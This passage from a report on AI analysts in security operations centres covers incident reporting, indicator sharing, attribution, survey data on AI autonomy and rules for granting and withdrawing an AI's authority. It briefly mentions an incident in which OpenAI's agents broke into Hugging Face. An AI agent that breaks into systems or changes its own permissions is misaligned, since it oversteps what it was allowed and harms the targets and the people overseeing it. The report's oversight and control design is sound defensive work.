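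A person should approve any declaration that the root cause has been fixed, preferably after somebody has repeated the attack on a repaired copy of the machine. The declaration changes nothing on the network, but people stop looking once they believe it, and an intruder who still has a way in can return. The models in SecRespond were also consistently worse at planning repairs than at investigating. The AI analyst doesn't need approval to report that a repair has failed, because a false report of that kind only creates some extra work.

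### Sharing indicators and naming a group

Sharing indicators quickly can help other companies find the same attacker, but a bad indicator can harm every company that acts on it. If the indicator is an address at a large hosting provider, companies might block thousands of innocent websites, and a correction may not reach everyone. The shared data could also reveal confidential details about the victim or show the intruder that they have been detected.

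The right oversight for sharing an indicator depends on what it is and who receives it. An AI analyst could send the hash of a malicious file to a trusted group under supervision, perhaps with a ten-minute delay in which a person can stop it. Software should first check that the file isn't a common legitimate program. IP addresses and domain names need a closer look because innocent people may use them too, so it is better for a person to approve those before they are shared, along with anything the SOC makes public.

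Naming a group is useful inside the SOC as a hypothesis. If an AI analyst suspects APT28, it can search for tools the group often uses. It doesn't need approval for this, because a wrong guess wastes only a few queries. It should also list the alternatives, including an unknown group, so that people don't settle on one name too early. A person should approve the name before it goes into a report, because executives may use it to decide what to protect, and other companies may repeat it as fact.

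Waiting for that approval does little harm, since containment doesn't depend on the attacker's name. A SOC analyst's approval isn't enough to name a state. A company should normally leave that decision to governments, which have intelligence it lacks and must deal with the diplomatic consequences.

### Notifying regulators and the public

Some laws give companies little time to report an intrusion. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. A rule adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors.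 An authorised officer signs the disclosure for the company.

An AI analyst can collect the facts for an incident report, track the deadlines and write the draft. Speed is a poor reason to let it submit the report too, because even a 24-hour deadline leaves time for a person to read the draft. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that responders check the accuracy of AI-written incident updates before anyone sends them. This check is especially important for legal reports, because a company may still be held responsible for a false statement after correcting it.

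The reports also require judgements that can't be made from logs alone. Whether an intrusion is material depends on the company's finances and customers as well as on which files were taken. NIS2's early warning must indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act, and the final report must describe the likely root cause. An AI analyst's mistaken explanation could therefore end up in a legal document. Neither law requires the company to name the attacker, so it can meet both deadlines before the attacker has been identified.

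A company can also miss a reporting deadline because its AI analyst closed the alert. It may be unclear whether the company became aware of an incident when the software identified it or when a person read the finding. It is safest for the system to notify a named person as soon as it detects signs of a reportable incident, even if its confidence is low.

### What SOCs allow today

Most SOCs that use AI are still cautious. The most quoted figures come from Kohgadai's survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, which the research firm ViB carried out. Kohgadai is a marketing director at Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst.

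People often quote the survey as finding that 57% of teams using AI review every verdict and that 30% let AI carry out even low-risk actions ("only 30%" in Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*). The 57% is correct, but it applies to the 40% of respondents who already use AI, or about 100 teams, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

The 30% is misleading because it leaves out teams that allow more:

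| What the AI may do | Share of teams using AI |
|---|---|
| Triage only, with read-only access | 13% |
| Recommend actions that people carry out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions | 30% |
| Carry out low-risk and medium-risk actions | 13% |

Forty-three percent let AI carry out at least low-risk actions, but none allow it full autonomy without supervision. A team can automate some actions and still review every verdict. For example, an AI analyst can isolate a laptop at once and leave the case open until a person has reviewed it.

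The caution seems reasonable given what these teams report about accuracy. Only 30% said that the AI's verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, while 22% said they match 50% to 69% of the time. Yet 19% use the vendor's accuracy figures to validate the AI, and 5% have no formal validation process.

A survey by the security company Darktrace, *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), gives a much lower figure for autonomy. In it, 14% of respondents said AI can act independently in their SOC, and 70% said it can act with human approval. The two surveys' results aren't directly comparable, because they worded their options differently and Darktrace's had no separate option for low-risk actions approved in advance.

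Chief information security officers were also twice as likely as threat analysts to say that their AI can act independently (18% compared with 9%). Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate how advanced their systems are, but the gap may also arise because the two groups work at different companies. Either way, an executive who plans to delegate a decision should first check what the system can already do. One team learned of Microsoft's automatic containment only after the feature had caused an emergency.

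Many SOCs also use AI without having decided where it fits. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow, so some may never have set limits on what the AI can do. According to Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection software, an engineering team at a large online platform said at a security conference in August 2026 that it had replaced unconstrained autonomy with a more limited design.

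### What government agencies recommend

The joint guidance says that the people who design or operate a system should decide when it needs approval, and that the AI agent should never decide this itself. It also advises companies to classify each action by its likelihood, impact and reversibility. This is close to the cost rule, but the guidance is less explicit about weighing the harm from waiting.

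Taken literally, the joint guidance would rule out most AI analysts. It recommends using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive, but security logs contain passwords, private activity and details of a company's weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate's separate, more permissive advice on cyber defence supports using AI to triage alerts and run several responses at machine speed, as long as people oversee high-impact decisions. The two probably differ because the joint guidance covers AI agents in every kind of business. The advice on cyber defence is more useful for a SOC.

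The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) kept to this position after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a statement on July 24, it encouraged companies to keep adopting AI for defence, but to start with lower-risk uses and have clear approval points for riskier ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has less finished guidance on this question. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), includes AI-enabled defence as one of three subjects, and NIST was still discussing changes for the next draft in May 2026 (NIST, 2026). According to a summary by the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, companies following the profile should give every AI system's actions a human owner and define who approves AI-assisted defence.

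NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a workshop on the subject warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may develop faster than people can respond. Such speed makes it risky to require human approval for every action, but it is also a reason to limit what an agent can do before anyone notices it has failed.

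### Widening and withdrawing authority

A SOC should grant an AI analyst authority for one kind of action at a time. Good results in isolating laptops don't show that it can safely suspend administrators' accounts, and results from an office network may not carry over to a factory. The Australian Signals Directorate advises companies to test AI tools in their own environment, with noisy data, missing information and malicious activity.

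The SOC can begin by having the AI record what it would have done while analysts make their own decisions without seeing its choice. Suppose the company will accept mistakes in up to 2% of account suspensions. If the AI's first 150 proposed suspensions all prove correct, the company can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 2%. If one proves wrong, reaching the same confidence would take about 240 proposals in total, with no further mistakes. This tests only whether the proposed suspensions were justified, so the SOC also needs staged attacks to find out how often the AI fails to propose a suspension when it should.

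Allie Mellen, the Forrester analyst who dismissed the autonomous SOC in 2022, now advises buyers to check whether a system gives consistent answers, according to Vectra AI. A SOC can test this by running the same cases several times, and can withhold authority to act on any kind of case where the proposed action keeps changing.

The next step is to let the AI act under supervision on a small group of machines, then expand the group if the results stay good. Kohgadai reports that the teams with the largest gains give the AI more autonomy as their measurements justify it. This practice could plausibly explain the gains, but those teams may simply be better run, and his company benefits when customers automate more.

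The SOC should set the conditions for withdrawing authority before it grants any. If an AI analyst normally gets 1% of its isolations wrong, there is about a 2% chance that four or more of the next 100 will be wrong, so four mistakes would be a good reason to require human approval again while somebody investigates. A single serious error, such as isolating a machine on the list of exceptions, should also be enough. The joint guidance recommends automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and agents should never be able to change their own permissions.

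Past test results also become less useful when the system changes. A new model, revised instructions or a new source of logs can change which mistakes the AI makes, so the SOC should repeat at least part of the test before restoring the AI's full authority. The provider of a hosted model may change it, so the SOC should ask for a contract that requires notice of changes.

Withdrawing an AI's authority is practical only if people can take over the work. In Kohgadai's survey, the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day, and the median investigation took nearly 45 minutes. Investigating them all by hand would take about 75 hours of work a day, but 35% of SOCs had fewer than ten full-time analysts. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing how defence continues when the AI fails. For a small SOC, that means practising with the AI switched off and deciding beforehand which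 alerts people will investigate first.
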